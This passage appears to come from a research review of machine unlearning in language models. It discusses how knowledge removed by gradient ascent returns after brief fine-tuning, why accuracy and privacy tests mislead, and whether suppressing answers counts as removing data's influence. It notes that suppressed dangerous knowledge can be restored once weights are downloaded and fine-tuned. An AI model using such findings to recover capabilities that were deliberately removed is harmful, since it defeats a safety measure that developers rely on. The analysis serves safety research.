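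Xu and colleagues explain such recoveries by noting that a small weight change, particularly in the last layers, can shift the logits enough to ruin accuracy while leaving most internal features intact. After a single removal request with gradient ascent, the main directions of variation in Yi-6B's activations were nearly unchanged at every layer. Quick recovery is therefore evidence against the knowledge being gone, but it doesn't show whether the model had been suppressing specific answers or had become unsure in general, since brief fine-tuning could reverse either.

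A failure to recover is also ambiguous. After 100 requests with gradient ascent at a high learning rate, accuracy was zero on both sets, and fine-tuning restored it only to about 2%. The model had lost the forget set along with nearly everything else. Accuracy alone was a poor sign of this damage before fine-tuning, because it had also collapsed in the runs that later recovered. The change in activations was a better sign. Their average distance from the original, measured along the two directions in which the original activations varied most, was 133 in this run and 12 in a recoverable run at a lower learning rate.

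A common privacy test gave misleading results in the same run. The test uses the least likely tokens in each passage to distinguish forget-set text from retain-set text, and a high score is supposed to mean that the model remembers the forget set. The score fell from 70.8% to 26.1% after unlearning and rose to 74.5% after fine-tuning, although accuracy was still only 2.1%. The rise reflected a change in probabilities rather than a return of knowledge.

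Of the methods tested, the one that came closest to lasting, selective forgetting updates only the most influential weights. Forget-set accuracy fell from 78.9% to 27.8%, and fine-tuning on unrelated data raised it only to 31.5%. But unlearning also lowered retain-set accuracy by 14.1 points, and the paper does not report fine-tuning this model on the forget set itself, which restored knowledge fastest in the other experiments. The paper's description of the forgetting as "seemingly irreversible" is fair.

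### What should count as unlearning

Yoon and colleagues argue that researchers use "machine unlearning" for too many goals. They would reserve the term for removing the influence of a precisely defined set of training data, so that the model is nearly indistinguishable from one retrained without that data. By this standard, a fall to chance accuracy on WMDP is capability suppression, because the test provides neither a retrained model for comparison nor a defined set of training data to remove.

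A model trained on another company's mathematical reasoning without permission illustrates the difference between suppressing answers and removing the influence of data. Unlearning could stop the model from answering the questions in that dataset but leave the general skill it gained from them. If a model retrained without the data would lack that skill, the data still influences the unlearned model.

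The main reply is that not answering is often enough. If the risk is that users will obtain private data or dangerous instructions, a model that reliably withholds them removes that risk, even if the information remains in its weights. Yoon and colleagues accept this when the only goal is to control outputs. They object when a developer also claims to have removed the data's influence, or needs the result to survive later changes such as fine-tuning. On this view, suppression may be adequate for a model that people can only query through a company's service, but it protects much less once they can download and fine-tune the weights.

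Triantafillou and colleagues also want to divide the field, but they define "unlearning" differently. They call the removal of specific examples "untraining" and keep "unlearning" for the removal of a whole concept or behavior, of which the forget set is only a sample. Removing dangerous knowledge is therefore unlearning in their terms but not in those of Yoon and colleagues. Both groups agree that each goal needs its own tests. Testing whether particular documents were in the training data suits a deletion request, but a model could pass that test and still retain all the dangerous information those documents shared with others.
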